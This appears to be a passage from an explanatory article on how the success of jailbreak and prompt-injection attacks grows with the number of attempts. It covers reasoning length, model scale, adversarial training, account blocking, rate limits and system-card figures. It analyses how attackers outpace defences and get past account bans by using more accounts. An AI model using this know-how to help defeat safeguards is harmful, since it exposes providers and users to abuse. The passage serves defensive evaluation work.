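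Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, limiting their reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens (pieces of words). Longer reasoning helped against prompt injection. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every limit.

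If attackers can read a model's reasoning, longer reasoning gives them more chances to obtain harmful content. Wu and colleagues describe this with the formula for repeated attempts. If each token has at least a small chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful approaches 100% as the reasoning gets longer. When they scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the limit on reasoning length rose.

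Extra reasoning may also add less robustness to models that are less robust to begin with. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports this pattern, though less robust models did benefit when the researchers weakened the attack.

### Larger models and adversarial training

Making a model larger doesn't reliably protect it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* measured how often GCG, the automated search mentioned earlier, changed text classifiers' outputs. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. On spam, making a model roughly fifty times larger made it easier to attack.

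Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it, worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. But success still rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, so the training increased how much computation an attacker needed without stopping the attacks.

The paper also compares how much computation the attacker and defender need. For a given model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by less than doubling the computation used for the attack. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, the defender will eventually have the advantage. The comparison somewhat understates the defender's position, because the defender trains the model once, whereas the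 attacker needs new computation for every input unless one attack works on many inputs.

The protection also depended on the form of the attack. Training against text added at the end of an input did not reliably protect any model against text added at the beginning.

### Blocking accounts

Providers can limit the number of attempts as well as the chance that each one succeeds. Suppose p = 0.001 for some request, and each failed attempt leads to a permanent block with probability 0.01. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.001 and loses the account with probability 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999. The chance that success comes first is

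0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999) ≈ 9.1%

Without blocks, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed. With ten accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.091)^10, or about 61%, and with 32 accounts it passes 95%.

An account in this example lasts for about 91 attempts on average, so the attacker's budget is counted in accounts instead of attempts. For very hard requests, the chance of success per account is about 100 times p. This is still proportional to p, so a power law in attempts becomes a power law in accounts with the same exponent. The curve levels off only for attackers who can't get more accounts, so the effectiveness of blocking depends on how well other checks stop people from opening new ones.

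Providers also have to avoid blocking ordinary users. An improved version of the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. If that rate applied to each message and a single flag blocked the account, 83% of ordinary users would lose their accounts within 100 messages.

A provider could instead wait for a cluster of flags before blocking a user. If false flags were independent, an ordinary user would have about a one in 70 million chance of ten or more in a given set of 50 messages. An attacker whose attempts triggered the filter half the time would reach ten flags after about 20 attempts. In practice false flags are probably not independent. A virologist or a security researcher may trigger the filter repeatedly, and the rule would then block some of the people with the best reasons to ask.

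Rate limits slow the attacker down. At 100 attempts a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days, during which the provider may replace the model or its filters. None of these limits apply to open-weight models that attackers run on their own computers, and the limits do little once somebody has published a jailbreak that works on the first try.

### Success rates in system cards

Some of the best public data on how defended models hold up over different numbers of attempts comes from prompt injection tests, many of them in the system cards that developers publish with new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every target had been equally easy to break and the attempts had been independent, the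 success rate would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

These measurements are consistent with a wide range of success rates at 1,000 attempts. If −log(ASR) keeps falling at the rate it did between ten and a hundred attempts, the success rate will reach about 82%. If the remaining targets are unbreakable, it will stay at 63%.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, without additional safeguards, attacks on the model while it operated a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With the safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. A power law through the two figures without safeguards reaches 57.1% after about 21 attempts, so if the safeguards only slowed the attack, they raised the number of attempts needed about tenfold. This estimate is fragile. The rates at 200 attempts match 11/14 and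 8/14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios, in which case the safeguards changed the result in just three.

Developers differ in how much they report. VentureBeat compared the documents for several 2026 models:

| Developer and model | Prompt injection tests | Attempt budgets reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, an attack tool called Shade, and 129 browser environments | 1, 10 and 100 on the benchmark; 1 and 200 for coding and computer use |
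| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Internal test with known attacks | One score |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | None | None |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks | No series |

A single score against known attacks doesn't show the slope of the curve or how the model would fare against new attacks. In an outside test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, also reported by VentureBeat, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation over several turns. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figure. The two rates come from different kinds of attack, so they don't show how success grows with the number of attempts for either kind.

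Newer Claude models do much better, but on a different benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. But the later card for Claude Fable 5.1, quoted in the first section, gives 4.8% for Opus 5, also after 15 attempts. The attacks or the model's settings presumably changed between the two tests, so comparisons between models are only reliable within one card.

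It is also hard to estimate the slope from success rates this low. The rate for Opus 5 in the Fable 5.1 card rose almost in proportion to the number of attempts between one and ten, as it would under almost any distribution of p. It would take many more attempts to show whether the curve flattens.

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those are a random sample of similar scenarios, then by the rule of three, the same attacker with the same budget could still succeed in up to 2.3% of such scenarios. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its card.

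A model's curve can also differ greatly between tasks. Opus 4.6 was very vulnerable when operating a computer but resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant, built on the same model, that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. By the rule of three, there could still be up to a 95% chance that at least one of another 6,000 independent attempts would succeed. Willison advises against using such a system wherever a successful attack could do irreversible damage.
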